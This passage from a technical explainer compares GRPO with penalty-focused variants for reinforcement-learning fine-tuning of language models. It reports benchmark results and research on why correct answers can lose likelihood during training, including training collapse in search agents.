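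With rewards of 1 and 0, this weight equals the size of the advantage that GRPO assigns to a failed answer before dividing by the standard deviation. NOPO therefore keeps GRPO's way of weighting wrong answers, drops the rewards for answers that passed, and makes the penalties fade. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved within 16 attempts on five coding, logic and maths benchmarks.

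| Model | Before training | GRPO | Zhu and colleagues' weighted method | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 52.1 |

These results support training on penalties alone when rewarding apparent successes would often reinforce mistakes. They don't show which method would work better with a perfect checker.

### Right answers can still become less likely

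A bounded loss and fresh samples don't prevent likelihood displacement. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) made a single GRPO update on one question at a time, restoring the original model after each. On some questions, the likelihood of the right answers fell or barely rose. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong answers, the likelihood of most of these right answers rose much more.

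As in DPO, the cause is the overlap between wrong and right answers. For example, one wrong answer to the question "How many odd primes are there below 30?" lists all the primes correctly but then leaves out 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token in that answer equally, including those in the correct steps that also appear in right answers.

Removing all penalties lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng, Ren and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on the tokens where it does the most harm to right answers, which they identify from the model's hidden states. This raised the average by 0.8 points for the same model, and by 0.8 to 2.4 points across all five comparisons. The largest gain came entirely from one benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0 to 47.5, a difference of only about five problems.

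The effect can be much more serious in models that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, right answers became steadily less likely between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After that, their likelihood fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

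Many wrong attempts in these runs began with a good search query and failed only later. By step 140, about 60% of them had retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt, but GRPO still penalised the query. As the model became less confident, low-probability wrong attempts produced larger gradients, which further lowered the likelihood of correct answers.

Deng, Li and colleagues stopped the collapse with a penalty that applies only when an action has become less likely overall, and only to the tokens responsible. Average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks were 45% higher than with plain GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO tends to collapse in this setting, so these relative gains probably show the benefit of avoiding collapse more than how much the penalty would improve a stable run.
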